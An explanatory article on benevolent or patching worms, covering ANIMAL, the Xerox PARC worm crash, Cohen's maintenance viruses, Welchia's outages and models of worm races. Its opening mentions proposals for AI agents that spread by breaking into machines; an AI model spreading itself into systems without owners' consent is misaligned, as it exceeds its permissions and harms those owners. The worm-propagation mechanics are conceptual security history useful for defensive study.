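# Benevolent worms and self-spreading defensive agents

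## What is a benevolent worm, and where did the idea come from?

A benevolent worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, usually by breaking in, and that its author releases with the stated aim of helping the machines' owners. The typical example is a patching worm, which closes a security hole on each machine it reaches. Security writers also call these programs white worms, anti-worms, predators and nematodes. Programmers have released a handful of them since the late 1990s, but most security practitioners reject the practice. Recent proposals would use AI agents for this, meaning language models connected to tools so that they can carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

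### One home router

Suppose a household has used the same router for five years to connect its devices to the internet. The router is a small computer running its maker's software, and the login page for its settings contains a mistake that lets a certain kind of malformed request get past the password check. This mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its settings that lets an outsider do something the owner did not allow. An exploit is a method or piece of code that uses a vulnerability to gain access, in this case a short script that sends the malformed request. When the maker learns of the mistake, it corrects the code and publishes the correction, called a patch, on its website. This router does not update itself, so it stays vulnerable until someone in the household installs the patch.

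An attacker can find the router without knowing that the household exists. Scanning, which means contacting many network addresses to find vulnerable machines, will turn up the router along with thousands of others of the same model. The attacker could then run the exploit against each one in turn. A worm, which is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without a person's help, automates this work. Once on the router, it scans from there for another vulnerable router, runs the exploit and leaves a copy, which does the same. If every copy produces two more, the tenth round of copying alone adds 1,024 routers.

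The attacker often turns these routers into a botnet, a set of compromised machines controlled by one operator, who might direct them all to send traffic to one website until it stops working. The attacker may also leave a backdoor, a hidden way for someone other than the owner to control the machine, such as a second password that never appears in the settings. Installing the maker's patch would fix the login page but might well leave that password in place. Cleaning a machine and patching it are therefore separate jobs, and a program may do only one of them.

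### Why the idea appeals

The household has little reason to act, because its router still works and the flood of traffic lands on somebody else's website. Even when a patch exists, it helps only if someone installs it. In a comment on security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security (2026), a reader points out that Microsoft had patched the Windows vulnerability behind WannaCry and NotPetya months before either worm struck and did great damage in 2017.

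A patching worm looks like a solution for machines whose owners have done nothing to patch them. It enters through the same security hole an attacker would use, so it needs neither a customer list nor the owner's cooperation. Ordinary patch management misses these machines because it installs updates through software the owner has agreed to run.

There is also a moral argument, which David Harley, a researcher at the antivirus company ESET, set out on the company's blog WeLiveSecurity in 2011. He was replying to a columnist who had proposed a self-copying program that would install itself on any computer without virus protection. Harley wrote that the owner of an unprotected, connected machine endangers other people as well, so one can argue for protecting it by force, with or without the owner's knowledge. He thought this position was defensible but not unequivocally correct. He also questioned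 its premise, because a computer without antivirus software may have other defences, which its owner may have chosen. Similarly, a program that reaches the router from outside can detect the faulty login page, but it cannot determine whether the household forgot the update or put it off because another device in the house stops working with the new version.

### Consent, repair and disabling

Arguments about benevolent worms often conflate acts that differ in what the owner agreed to and what the owner is left with afterwards. Suppose a household ticks a box in its router's settings marked "fetch updates from nearby routers and pass them on". New versions could then travel from router to router without a central server, reaching only routers whose owners had agreed. This is replication by consent, and it needs no exploit because nobody breaks in.

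Breaking into a router to repair it is different from breaking in to disable it. In the first case, a stranger's program enters through the faulty login page, installs the manufacturer's patch and moves on to the next router. The household's router is now safer, but someone they have never heard of has altered it. In the second case, the program enters the same way and wipes the router's storage, so the device can never again join a botnet or carry the household's traffic. Security people call this bricking, because the device becomes about as useful as a brick. The program's author may sincerely mean to protect the internet, but can hardly claim to have helped the router's owner.

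It is not always clear whether a program is repairing a device or disabling part of it. A program that cannot install the patch may close the hole by switching off remote login altogether. That is a repair for a household that never used remote login, but a fault with no visible cause for a shop whose technician looks after the router from another town. ESET uses a separate term, "righteous malware", for code that governments and police forces deploy for their own benefit at the target's expense, to distinguish it from a "good virus" that backs up a database or patches a system.

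### ANIMAL, 1975

The earliest self-copying programs did not break into anything. In the early 1970s Bob Thomas, of the engineering firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, wrote Creeper, a demonstration program that moved between computers on the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. Ray Tomlinson then made a version that sometimes copied itself as it moved. Shoch and Hupp report in *The "Worm" Programs* (1982) that a companion program called Reaper travelled the same network, finding copies of Creeper and logging them out. Reaper was arguably the first predator, though both programs belonged to one small community of researchers, and Reaper removed only that community's own experiment.

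ANIMAL, a guessing game for Univac mainframes, got much further. John Walker, who later worked on the drafting program AutoCAD, wrote it in 1974 and tells its story in a 1985 letter, which he reproduces on his website in *The Animal Episode*. He grew tired of posting magnetic tapes to the many other Univac users who asked for the game, so in January 1975 he wrote a routine called PERVADE and attached it to ANIMAL. While a player answered questions about an animal, PERVADE ran in the background and examined every directory the player had permission to change. Where it found no copy of ANIMAL, or an older one, it wrote in the current version. It checked carefully to avoid overwriting unrelated programs with the same name.

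Several users shared some of those directories, and the next person to play the game spread it to their own. Eventually a user with special privileges played it, and the game copied itself into the system library. From there, it could spread to every directory on a machine with hundreds of users in a matter of days. Tapes carried it between sites, and about a week after Walker released it in San Francisco, it had reached another of his company's computers, near Washington, D.C.

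ANIMAL fits none of the three acts neatly. It used no vulnerability, since it did only what each player's own permissions allowed, and Walker insists that it never subverted the system's security. But the players did not know what it was doing, and he concedes that people would later call the method a classic Trojan horse, a seemingly innocent program that does something hidden. It also caused some disruption. On Univac's system, typing a directory's name ran the program that had arrived there most recently, an obscure feature that engineers near Washington relied on to start their software. When ANIMAL was the newest program there, someone who wanted a thermal design program would find the computer asking them to think of an animal. Walker had taken great care over safety, and the game itself was harmless, but he had no way of knowing about the engineers' habit.

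Walker's colleagues talked of releasing a second self-copying program, HUNTER, that would replace every copy of ANIMAL and then delete itself on a set date. Walker objected that a single surviving copy, perhaps on an archive tape that someone kept for decades, would be enough to start the spread again. Nobody released HUNTER, although a column in *Scientific American* later reported a garbled version of the story as fact. In 1976 Univac brought out a new operating system that stored its file tables in a different format. PERVADE's safety checks could not interpret the new tables and found no directory eligible for a copy, so the spread stopped, though ANIMAL still worked as an ordinary game.

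An anonymous reader's comment posted on Schneier on Security in June 2026 claims that after ANIMAL reached the offices of Sperry, Univac's parent company, staff there adopted its technique to distribute operating system fixes automatically. If true, this would make ANIMAL a true ancestor of the patching worm. The commenter had heard the story in 1983 from an engineer who worked for the company. It could be true, since PERVADE already replaced old versions with new ones, which is most of what an updater does, and several people told Walker that Univac's own distribution tapes contained ANIMAL, though he never confirmed this. But Walker doesn't mention fixes in his account, and he says that no other programmer took on the task of adapting PERVADE to the 1976 system. The claim is best treated as an unconfirmed anecdote, because it rests on a second-hand recollection about a program whose story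 has changed in retelling.

### The night the Xerox worm went wrong

The word "worm" comes from John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), in which a "tapeworm" program spreads through a network and can't be stopped. John Shoch and Jon Hupp borrowed it around 1980 for an experiment at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center. The center had more than 100 Alto computers on one local network, and most of them did nothing at night but test their own memory. Shoch and Hupp wanted to combine the idle ones into a single large computer.

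Each of their worms consisted of segments, one to a machine. To grow, a segment scanned for idle machines by sending a short message to one address after another, starting from its own and working upwards. When an idle machine replied, the segment asked it to restart over the network and load its new program from the segment, and the machine fetched a copy through the standard procedure. The worm never seized control, because an Alto had to accept the request to restart and the design gave outsiders no way to force it.

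Shoch and Hupp knew that their worms depended on the goodwill of the people whose machines they used. Users sometimes left a disk spinning in an idle Alto, and Shoch and Hupp considered writing to it "a profoundly antisocial act". They therefore built the worms without the software needed to operate a disk, and could tell users so.

The hard part was keeping the worm's size steady. Every segment regularly reported its status to every other, which takes *n*(*n* − 1) messages a round for a worm of *n* segments, or 6 for three segments and 9,900 for a hundred. If a segment stayed silent too long, the others treated it as dead and started a replacement. But a network fault can also silence a working segment. Suppose a two-segment worm has one segment at each end of a cable, and someone briefly disconnects the repeater in the middle. Each segment treats the other as dead and starts a replacement,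 so when the connection is restored there are two worms instead of one.

One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines to test the control mechanism. In the morning they found dozens of Altos had crashed. When anyone restarted one, it began its memory test, then the worm took it over, loaded its program and crashed it again. Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy of the program had been corrupted in transit, so that each new segment failed as it started while the surviving segments kept spreading to more machines. They could not tell which machines were still sending out copies, and some were behind locked doors. They had worried about something like this beforehand and built in an emergency stop, a special packet that ordered every segment to halt. They sent it, and the worm stopped. It left 100 crashed machines around the building, and somebody had to restart each one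 in person because a crashed Alto could not use the network.

They then made the controls stricter. A segment that repeatedly failed to receive messages from the others now shut itself down, on the assumption that it was the faulty one, and a separate "worm watcher" program monitored the network and could shrink or kill any worm that outgrew its limits. After that the worms ran without trouble, one for more than a month. The worms displayed a cartoon of the day on people's screens, placed wake-up calls by telephone, and tested the network connections of as many as 120 machines at once, which would have been tedious to start by hand.

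Both sides of the later argument can cite this episode. A self-copying program did useful maintenance for people who had agreed to it, but it also crashed 100 computers of one type in one building, under its authors' supervision, through an error they never fully explained. The damage was limited to a morning's work because the authors had a stop packet, the worm contained no disk software, and someone could walk to every machine. A patching worm on the internet would reach many kinds of computers, and its author could not physically get to them.

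### Fred Cohen's maintenance viruses

Fred Cohen, who brought the computer virus into academic research, made the first sustained argument in favour of such programs. A virus inserts copies of itself into other programs and runs when they run, whereas a worm spreads as a standalone program. Cohen had the idea of the virus in 1983 as a student at the University of Southern California, and his professor, Leonard Adleman, suggested the name. Zandi (2014), in *Computer Virus*, a profile for the university, reports that Cohen first tested how fast a virus would spread on a computer he administered himself, and then worked on defences until 1992.

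In 1991 Fred Cohen published *A Case for Benevolent Viruses*, in which he complained that researchers had "not adequately considered the potential for beneficial uses". His standard example was the maintenance virus, which would spread through a computer system deleting old files, freeing disk space and checking for errors, all tasks that administrators already did by hand. In *Interview with Fred Cohen*, an undated interview with the magazine *Alive*, he said such a program is like any other except that it saves labour by distributing itself. He also had a more ambitious scheme, which IT World Canada's *Viruses* describes as turning computing upside down. Long-lived programs would move around a network and use machines as they needed them, so that in effect the hardware ran on the software. The Xerox worms had done this on a small scale.

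Cohen uses the word "benevolent" loosely. He told the interviewer that a benevolent virus is one that somebody uses for good purposes, that good and bad are relative, and that even a very malicious virus might count as beneficial when the target is an enemy. By that definition, a virus can be benevolent without serving the interests of the computer's owner. His actual examples are much milder, such as a maintenance virus that an administrator could choose to run without breaking into anything.

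Fred Cohen, who proposed benevolent viruses, says that colleagues tried to keep him from getting research grants and that a conference censored his paper on the subject. Vesselin Bontchev, a virus researcher at the University of Hamburg, gave a considered reply in *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?*, which traced much of the quarrel to the two sides' different definitions of a virus. WeLiveSecurity's *Worms and Leeches* (2008) treated the proposal as an old idea that people periodically reinvent. By then it had already been tried outside research. In 2003, a worm called Welchia began breaking into strangers' Windows computers to patch them, without the administrator's permission that a maintenance virus could have had.

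## What happened when patching worms were released?

Welchia, which some antivirus companies called Nachi, appeared on 18 August 2003, a week after a malicious worm named Blaster. Blaster crashed Windows computers and directed infected ones to attack a Microsoft website. It exploited a vulnerability that Microsoft had patched on 16 July. Donelan's *A large-scale view of recent worm attacks*, a set of slides for network operators, lists two warnings from the US Department of Homeland Security and extensive press coverage between the patch and the worm, yet many owners had not installed the patch. Conditions for a patching worm were about as good as they could be, because the patch was free and a malicious worm was already spreading among the people who had not installed it.

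### How Welchia spread and what it repaired

Griffith (2004), in *Nachi to the Rescue?*, followed the worm on a test machine. A copy of Welchia first checked that it had an internet connection. It then took a block of 65,536 addresses, for instance the one its own machine belonged to, and sent each address in turn a ping, a short message that prompts a computer to reply. When a machine replied, Welchia sent it an exploit for the flaw that Blaster used, in the part of Windows that lets one computer request work from another. The exploit made the new machine connect back to the sender, and the sender then had it download a copy of the worm.

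The copy ended Blaster's process on its new machine and deleted Blaster's file. If Microsoft's patch was missing, the worm downloaded it from Microsoft's website, installed it and restarted the computer so the patch would take effect. Then the copy began sending its own pings. It deleted itself once the computer's clock reached 2004.

Welchia often failed to patch computers properly. The antivirus company F-Secure found eight download addresses in the code, covering English, Korean and two Chinese versions of Windows, so a computer running German Windows could catch the worm and receive no patch. Griffith adds that Welchia ignored the settings some companies use to route web traffic through an intermediary server, so on those networks the download failed and the worm spread anyway. Even where the download worked, Microsoft warned in *Virus alert about the Nachi worm* that Welchia installed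 the patch improperly, which might leave the computer vulnerable and cause trouble when its owner tried to install the patch correctly. The patch did not appear in Windows's list of installed programs, so an administrator who looked there would have thought it missing. On 10 September Microsoft published a newer patch that replaced the first one, and every machine that Welchia had fixed needed updating again.

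Welchia also spread through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software that Blaster had never used. Microsoft had patched that flaw in March, but Welchia did not install the March patch, so a server it entered this way stayed open to other attackers. Vincent Weafer of the antivirus company Symantec pointed out in Naraine's *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc* (2003) that people who had already patched against Blaster could still catch Welchia, although the worm had nothing useful left to do for them.

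### Why the pings did more harm than Blaster

The Chinese University of Hong Kong's *MSBLAST.D (W32/Nachi) Worm* contains the log of a honeypot, a computer that researchers leave exposed to observe attacks. Microsoft's patch was installed at 15:17:39 on 19 August, and the machine was running again by 15:19:12. Ten seconds later it began sending pings to consecutive addresses. It sent 77 in about eight tenths of a second, a rate that would have covered a block of 65,536 addresses in under twelve minutes. Attard (2003), in a message to the mailing list of the North American Network Operators' Group, described infected machines that sent more than 500,000 pings an hour, which is somewhat faster.

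Weaver and Ellis (2006), in *White worms don't work*, attribute the difference between Blaster and Welchia to how they scanned. Blaster scanned slowly, and its connection attempts looked like ordinary traffic, which networks and computers adjust to when they are busy. Welchia sent pings at a high rate however congested the network became.

Each ping was 92 bytes long, so one machine sending them at the honeypot's pace produced roughly 70 kilobits a second, a little more than a dial-up modem could carry. The pings did damage because there were so many of them, sent to such a wide range of addresses. A router has to handle every packet separately, however small, and the equipment maker Cisco told customers that the pings were overloading its devices' processors and making them drop traffic.

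Welchia made things worse by pinging whole blocks of addresses in order, including unused ones. When a ping arrives for an address on a local network, the router has to find out which machine holds that address, so it broadcasts a request to all of them. If no machine has the address, they have all processed the request for nothing. Pearson (2003), in *ICMP on Abilene*, reported that these broadcasts were making some campus routers unstable. He ran a security centre for American research networks and was seeing peaks of about 450,000 pings a second on Abilene, the network that joined many US universities. In a message to the operators' list, Abrahamsson (2004) described a switch that easily handled the scanning itself, but the broadcasts came to about 11 megabits a second on every port and cut off older equipment completely.

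The flood was uneven because, according to Donelan, each copy concentrated on its own address block, neighbouring blocks and a built-in list of 76 networks that he thought were in China or elsewhere in the Asia-Pacific region. An organisation with thousands of Windows machines in adjacent blocks therefore got the heaviest traffic from its own computers, while researchers who watched unused parts of the internet for signs of worms would have seen few infections. Lewinski (2004), in *Nachi*, said that before the worm expired, it accounted for about half of all incoming traffic flows at his company.

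Downloading the patch added to the network load. Security experts told The Irish Times, in *Virus cripples Air Canada check-in counters*, that many computers on one network were trying to download it at once. Each successful installation then forced an unscheduled restart. A household might barely notice a restart, but Weaver and Ellis point out that restarting a critical machine can do more damage than leaving it infected with a worm that does not make it unstable.

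### The Navy, an airline and the visa system

The US Navy suffered one of the best-documented outages. Its contractor EDS was building the Navy Marine Corps Intranet, which had about 97,000 users at the time and would eventually have some 400,000. A Navy spokeswoman told IT World Canada that Welchia reached the unclassified part of the network at 3:05 p.m. on 18 August, the day the worm appeared. Route Fifty, in *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003), reported that web services almost stopped on 50,000 PCs. That Thursday, about 5,000 computers still had problems, according to Nextgov's *Virus worms into NMCI* (2003). Some were in small, remote offices where the log-on settings prevented a fix over the network, so the contractor had to send people there. By Friday the network was about 95% operational.

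Accounts of the severity differ. Weaver (2003), writing to the security mailing list Bugtraq that same Thursday, cited a press report that three quarters of the network had been unusable, and called the incident the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. EDS denied that the network had gone down and said there were intermittent delays, though as the contractor it had an interest in saying so. The figure of 50,000 PCs would correspond to about half the users.

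The Navy had been testing the patch, because earlier patches had caused trouble, and was preparing to install it that week. Its antivirus software had kept Blaster out, so Welchia had no Blaster to remove from this network and at best installed the patch a few days early. Captain Chris Christopher, a senior officer on the project, told Route Fifty that it would have been nice to send out the patch two days earlier. He was probably right, given what happened, but the worm had also bypassed the tests that the Navy ran to protect itself from bad patches.

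The worm began disrupting Air Canada on Tuesday 19 August. It hit check-in counters and call centres but not flight operations systems, a spokeswoman told The Irish Times. The Associated Press, in *Computer virus hinders Air Canada operations*, reported that staff checked in passengers by hand across the country and that long queues formed in Vancouver. A Canadian news story archived by NANOG (2003), the network operators' group, reported that most flights that day were delayed by 25 minutes. It also said the airline was already struggling with layoffs and the previous week's major blackout, and it blamed more than one offshoot of Blaster, so Welchia may not have caused the whole delay.

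The State Department's outage came five weeks later, on 23 September. The department checked visa applicants against a database of nearly 15 million records on known or suspected terrorists and other criminals, and the database was unavailable for nine hours. Enterprise Systems Journal, in *State Department Blames Welchia Virus for Shutdown* (2003), reported that nobody anywhere could get a US visa during that time. Officials said the department had shut off the system because of Welchia, but they disagreed about whether the worm had reached it. One told Internet News, in *Welchia Hits State Department Computers*, that staff had detected the worm in the name-check system. Mary Swann, a department spokeswoman, denied this in IT World Canada's *State Department visa system disrupted by virus* and said the department had cut the system off as a precaution after finding Welchia elsewhere on its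 network.

The worm affected hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Kentucky state government computers, including some that handled food stamps, child support and Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes). Rodney Murphy, of the governor's technology office, told CBS News, in *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl*, that the worm did not destroy PCs or do anything "real harmful" to them, but that its scanning could slow a workstation until it was practically unusable.

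### Universities and cash machines

Welchia spread easily at universities because students were arriving with thousands of computers that the universities did not manage. Rowe (2003), of Oakland University in Michigan, told colleagues at other institutions that the worm's pings had "effectively stopped all traffic", with the blackout adding to the disruption. The University of Puget Sound announced in *First Blaster, then Nachi Worm Infect Campus Workstations* that the worm's traffic had taken its whole network offline at 11 a.m.

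Duke University had about 350 infected computers, which together sent several hundred thousand pings a minute, overloading its routers and causing a brief outage. Its security officer, Chris Cramer, told the Duke Chronicle (*Viruses wreak havoc on Duke net*, 2003) that staff had blocked all pings from outside, although ping is a standard tool for finding faults and he would rather have kept it. He estimated that cleaning each computer by hand would take 10 to 15 minutes. That is roughly 60 to 90 hours of work for 350 computers, most of which he hoped the students would do themselves.

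A firewall kept Welchia out of the College of Eastern Utah for several weeks, but the worm got in on 29 September. Its traffic overloaded the firewall and lab computers restarted repeatedly, so the college cancelled its computer classes and asked everyone to switch off their machines. *NACHI worm cripples campus* (USU Eastern Eagle, 2003) reports that Eric Mantz, the chief information officer, stopped the restarts by setting the campus server clocks past 1 January 2004, the date on which the worm would delete itself. The labs were working again by three that afternoon.

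Welchia was still a nuisance in November. *Have worm?* (Donelan, 2003) relayed a report that more than 2,000 student computers at Dartmouth College had the worm and that the college had begun disconnecting infected machines. California State University, Long Beach, had found more than 200 and was pushing for an earlier upgrade to its dormitory network.

The University of Connecticut got better results without a worm. Students had to register their computers before using the network, and the university scanned each one during registration. *UConn's Residential Network Beat the Worms* (Rodrigues, 2003) reported that 9,100 students registered over four days in August. The scan found 2,500 vulnerable computers, 27% of the total, and the university sent their owners to a page where they downloaded and installed the patch. None of the 2,500 caught the worm or needed a visit from staff. The university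 could do this because it controlled access to its network, which nobody does for the internet as a whole, but it did reach the careless owners that patching worms are meant to reach.

Welchia also infected cash machines at two financial institutions in August, their manufacturer Diebold told Poulsen (2003) in *Nachi worm infected Diebold ATMs*. It was the first confirmed case of malicious code inside cash machines. The machines ran a version of Windows XP, and Diebold had failed to install a patch that had been available for over a month. The infected machines scanned so aggressively that the banks' security systems detected the traffic and cut them off. Diebold would not say how many machines were infected, but said that in many cases it had cleaned them the same day. A Diebold executive knew of no Diebold cash machines infected by Blaster, so here too Welchia may have infected machines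 that were previously clean.

### How many computers did anyone clean?

Van Dussen tracked the Nachi/Welchia worm for five months and posted *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath* to the network operators' list on 20 January 2004. He estimated that only about 20 to 30% of infected machines had ever been cleaned. He wrote that the worm stayed on the remaining "thousands, (millions?)" until they restarted after 1 January and it deleted itself.

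Van Dussen's estimate counts machines from which people had removed Welchia, and it does not indicate how many machines Welchia had rid of Blaster. It is also one operator's judgement, without a stated method, and his question mark shows that he was unsure of the total. But other observations fit it. Lewinski wrote on 16 January that the worm was basically dead and that ping traffic on his network had returned to its earlier level. The Hong Kong researchers saw pings fall gradually after 1 January, with several thousand a day still arriving that month, as one would expect if many machines kept running the worm until somebody restarted them.

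Welchia's expiry date seems to have removed more copies of the worm than months of warnings and clean-up tools did. Donelan had concluded from earlier outbreaks that telephone calls, emails and press coverage had little effect on whether home users repaired their computers. The expiry date counts in favour of Welchia's design, since without it the pings might have gone on for years. It also limits the benefit, because a copy that has deleted itself can't repair anything.

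The number of computers Welchia successfully patched is much harder to establish. Operators could count pings, but both patched and unpatched machines sent them. Welchia had no patch for some languages, some downloads failed, and Microsoft warned that the patch might not be installed properly, so the number of infected machines is only an upper limit on the number repaired. Blaster was still circulating a year later.

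### Was Welchia benevolent at all?

Weaver and Ellis argue that Welchia was not written to help. They say that it opened a backdoor on the machines it infected, and that its patching was meant to keep other intruders out and to remove a competitor that made the machines unstable. Attackers already routinely patched machines they had compromised, since a machine is more useful to an attacker who does not have to share it. Max Butler's 1998 worm, for example, patched US government computers and left him a way back in. Three antivirus researchers, Peter Ferrie, Péter Ször and Frédéric Perriot, had made much the same point about Welchia in *More core wars* (*Virus Bulletin*, 2004). They rejected the label "good worm" and proposed "jealous worm".

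The claim about the backdoor is doubtful. Welchia did open a network port on each machine, and Cisco, in *How to mitigate the effects of the Nachi worm*, described it as a port for "malicious jobs". According to Griffith's analysis, which includes a recording of the traffic, the worm's next victims connected to this port and received commands that made them download a copy. If so, a stranger who connected would have received commands but could not have given any. The Hong Kong notes disagree and place the remote control on the victim's side, but Griffith's analysis is more detailed and he reports no separate backdoor. The worm did leave a simple file server running that required no password, which was a weakness whether or not its author meant to exploit it.

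The expiry date also counts against the theory that the worm's author wanted sole control of the computers, since someone collecting them would have had little reason to give them all up after four and a half months. F-Secure found a hidden text in the code in which the author expressed love for a wife and baby, announced that the worm would remove itself in 2004 and apologised to someone called "zhongli". But the worm never displayed this text, which does not mention helping the computers' owners. Griffith found that Welchia also disguised itself by running under names that looked like ordinary parts of Windows, with descriptions copied from genuine ones, which made it harder for an owner to find and remove.

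A second version appeared on 12 February 2004. It removed a different worm, Mydoom, and tried to install several patches. According to F-Secure's *Welchi.B*, it might also display the words "LET HISTORY TELL FUTURE !" along with references to the atomic bombs of the Second World War. Whoever wrote it was using other people's computers to spread a political message as well as to make repairs.

Whoever wrote the first Welchia worm probably did want to clean up after Blaster. But its scanning and forced restarts caused outages at the organisations it hit, and the same code would have done the same damage if the intent had been malicious.

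### Cheese, Code Green, CRClean and Anti-Santy

A similar worm, Cheese, appeared in 2001, before Welchia. It targeted Linux computers that the Lion worm had compromised. Cheese entered through the backdoor Lion had left, closed it and scanned for other machines with the same backdoor. It did not fix the flaw that had let Lion in, so the machines it entered remained vulnerable to the same attack.

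Code Green and CRClean were responses to Code Red II, a worm that took over Windows web servers in the summer of 2001. Their authors published the code, but neither program is known to have spread in the wild. Weaver and Ellis likewise list Code Green as written, whereas Welchia was released. Code Green would have scanned for vulnerable servers, which generates traffic. CRClean would have waited until an infected server attacked the machine it was on, then gone back along the same path to clean the attacker. This would have avoided a flood of pings like Welchia's, but CRClean could have reached only servers that attacked a machine already running it.

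In December 2004, a worm called Santy was defacing websites that ran the forum software phpBB, which it found through Google searches. Anti-Santy, a worm released to counter it, broke in through the same flaw and altered the vulnerable page so that the exploit no longer worked. It then left a notice on the site saying that it had done so and that the owner should still upgrade. The notice was itself a defacement, but it told owners that someone had broken in and what they still had to do, which Welchia never did.

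## Can a patching worm outrun a malicious one?

Welchia appeared a week after Blaster, giving Blaster plenty of time to spread. A better worm might have been ready within minutes, and around 2003 several groups of researchers used equations and simulations to estimate what such a worm could achieve. Their results range from saving 3% of vulnerable machines to saving nearly all of them, mainly because they made different assumptions about speed and about whether one worm can enter a machine that another has already infected.

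### Why a head start is so hard to make up

A worm that scans at random spreads much like a simple infectious disease, so researchers model it with the same equations. Each infected machine keeps contacting others, but a contact becomes less likely to produce a new infection as fewer vulnerable machines remain. The number of infections therefore grows exponentially at first and then levels off. Shakkottai and Srikant, in *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms*, reproduce measurements of Code Red in 2001 that follow this curve.

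Now suppose two worms spread through the same hole, and each closes it behind itself, so that a machine stays with whichever worm arrives first. Let *N* be the number of vulnerable machines, *M* the number the malicious worm holds, *P* the number the patching worm holds, and *U* the number that neither has reached. If a copy of either worm finds *r* new victims a second when all the machines are still untouched, then

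d*M*/d*t* = *r* × *M* × *U*/*N*

d*P*/d*t* = *r* × *P* × *U*/*N*

Dividing the top line by *M* and the bottom line by *P* gives *r* × *U*/*N* in both cases. The two worms therefore always grow at the same percentage rate, which falls as the untouched machines run out. The ratio of *P* to *M* stays constant after the patching worm's release. If the malicious worm is thirty times as widespread at that moment, it will be thirty times as widespread at the end.

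Weaver and Ellis simulated such a race with 300,000 vulnerable machines and 200 scans a second from each copy. The worms scanned the internet's whole 32-bit address space, about 4.3 billion addresses, so only one scan in 14,300 hit a vulnerable machine and a copy needed about 72 seconds to find its first victim. The growth rate *r* is therefore about 0.014 per second, and the number of infections at first doubles about every 50 seconds. Starting from one copy, the malicious worm infects 30 machines in four minutes and 90% of the vulnerable machines in under 18 minutes.

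A patching worm released when 30 machines are infected starts with one machine against 30, so it ends with about 1 in 31, or 3%. In the median of 100 simulated runs, it saved slightly less than 3%. A small shortfall is expected because a single copy may find its first victim in ten seconds or in three minutes, and more runs fall below the average than above it. Releasing the patching worm at 0.1%, 1% or 10% infection had a negligible effect. Even a patching worm released at the same instant as the malicious one would be expected to save only half the machines.

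### Would a faster worm win?

A faster patching worm saves many more machines. If it spreads *k* times as fast as the malicious worm, its growth factor since release is the malicious worm's growth factor raised to the power *k*. With *k* = 2 and 30 machines infected at release, the patching worm reaches *P* = (*M*/30)² machines when the malicious worm has *M*. The two numbers must add up to 300,000, so the malicious worm ends with about 16,000 machines and the patching worm with 284,000, or 95%. A patching worm only 1.4 times as fast would save about half.

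The same equations give the share of machines saved for later releases:

| Machines infected at release | Time since the first infection | Saved at equal speed | Saved at twice the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4 minutes | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 7 minutes | 0.3% | 58% |
| 3,000 | 10 minutes | 0.03% | 3% |
| 30,000 | 12 minutes | 0.003% | 0.03% |

Doubling the speed is thus worth nothing much to a defender who is six minutes late.

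Weaver and Ellis reply that the defender cannot count on being faster, because the author of a malicious worm can use any technique that speeds up a patching worm. The author can collect a list of vulnerable addresses before release, called a hit list, so that the early copies waste no time scanning. The worm can also scan nearby addresses first, since vulnerable machines tend to sit close together. Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy tested this second technique in *Modeling and Analysis of Worm Interactions (War of the Worms)*. When their patching worm favoured nearby addresses and the malicious worm scanned at random, only 2.2% of machines ever caught the malicious worm. When the malicious worm also scanned nearby addresses half the time, the patching worm could at best limit it to 80% of machines.

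This argument is about what attackers could do, and in practice many did not do it. *Vigilante* (Costa, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2005) reports that Code Red took about 37 minutes to double and estimates that Blaster spread at a similar pace. At that rate a worm needs three hours to get from one machine to 30. A patching worm could well have been faster than Blaster, and Welchia did scan faster. But a worm that scans at random can only double its speed by doubling its traffic, and Welchia's pings had already overloaded routers. Slammer, which struck Microsoft's database software in 2003, doubled every 8.5 seconds. Its growth was limited by what the internet could carry, so there was hardly any capacity left for a patching worm. Weaver and Ellis expect that an "anti-Slammer" released at the same moment would have been just as disruptive until it stopped spreading.

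### Can one worm evict another?

In all of these calculations, the patching worm cannot recover a machine once the malicious worm has infected it. Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy, who had Welchia and Blaster in mind, instead assumed that the patching worm could enter an infected machine, remove the malicious worm and close the hole. Every unpatched machine is then open to the patching worm, so it spreads as if it were alone and eventually reaches them all. The damage depends on how many machines catch the malicious worm in the meantime and how long they stay infected.

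One simulation had 1,000 vulnerable machines and two worms modelled on Slammer. When the worms spread at the same speed and started together, the malicious one infected 35% of the machines at some point. When the patching worm was twice as fast, the malicious one infected 2%. The contest was over in seconds, and releasing the patching worm more than half a second late let the malicious one reach over half the machines.

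Their equations can also be solved for Weaver and Ellis's case, where 30 machines are infected when the patching worm is released and the two worms spread at equal speed. The share of machines that ever catch the malicious worm is then 1 − (ln 31)/30, or about 89%, but each infected machine is clean again after four or five minutes on average. Whether this is a success depends on what the malicious worm does in those minutes. Code Red and Blaster waited for a preset time before attacking websites, so a patching worm could have removed them quite late and still prevented the attacks. Witty, a 2004 worm, deleted small sections of the disk while it spread, and removing it later would not have restored them.

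To evict a malicious worm, a patching worm must first get into the infected machine, and malicious worms often leave no way in. Attackers may patch unrelated holes as well as the one they used, since they care less than a system administrator does about whether a patch breaks something. Other worms block later attacks by accident, because on some systems the exploit never returns control to the program it broke into, and the program stops responding. Weaver and Ellis list Slammer, Witty and Blaster on Windows 2000 as examples. A patching worm would normally use public exploits, which then fail. It can get in only if its author knows another hole, the malicious worm has a flaw of its own, or the attacker didn't care about being displaced. Cheese relied on such carelessness, entering through the backdoor that Lion had left open.

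Ordinary patch management has trouble with infected machines too, as Weaver and Ellis concede, because malware commonly disables the software that would remove it.

One malicious worm has driven out another on the real internet. Slides from ICIR (2005), an internet research centre in Berkeley, show that Code Red II killed off the original Code Red in 2001, then died off itself as its author had programmed. The original then came back, because Code Red II had not repaired the machines and enough of them were still vulnerable. Welchia also had an expiry date, and a machine on which its patch had failed would likewise have been left vulnerable.

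### Detecting the worm, and false alarms

A defender who wants to act when 30 machines are infected must detect the worm by then. Shakkottai and Srikant estimate that the number of machines someone must monitor to detect a worm early grows as *N*/ln *N*, where *N* is the number of vulnerable machines. For a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines, that means monitoring about 28,000 of them to detect it after 1.4 hours, when it has infected about a dozen. If any address on the internet could be a victim, the number to monitor rises to about 134 million.

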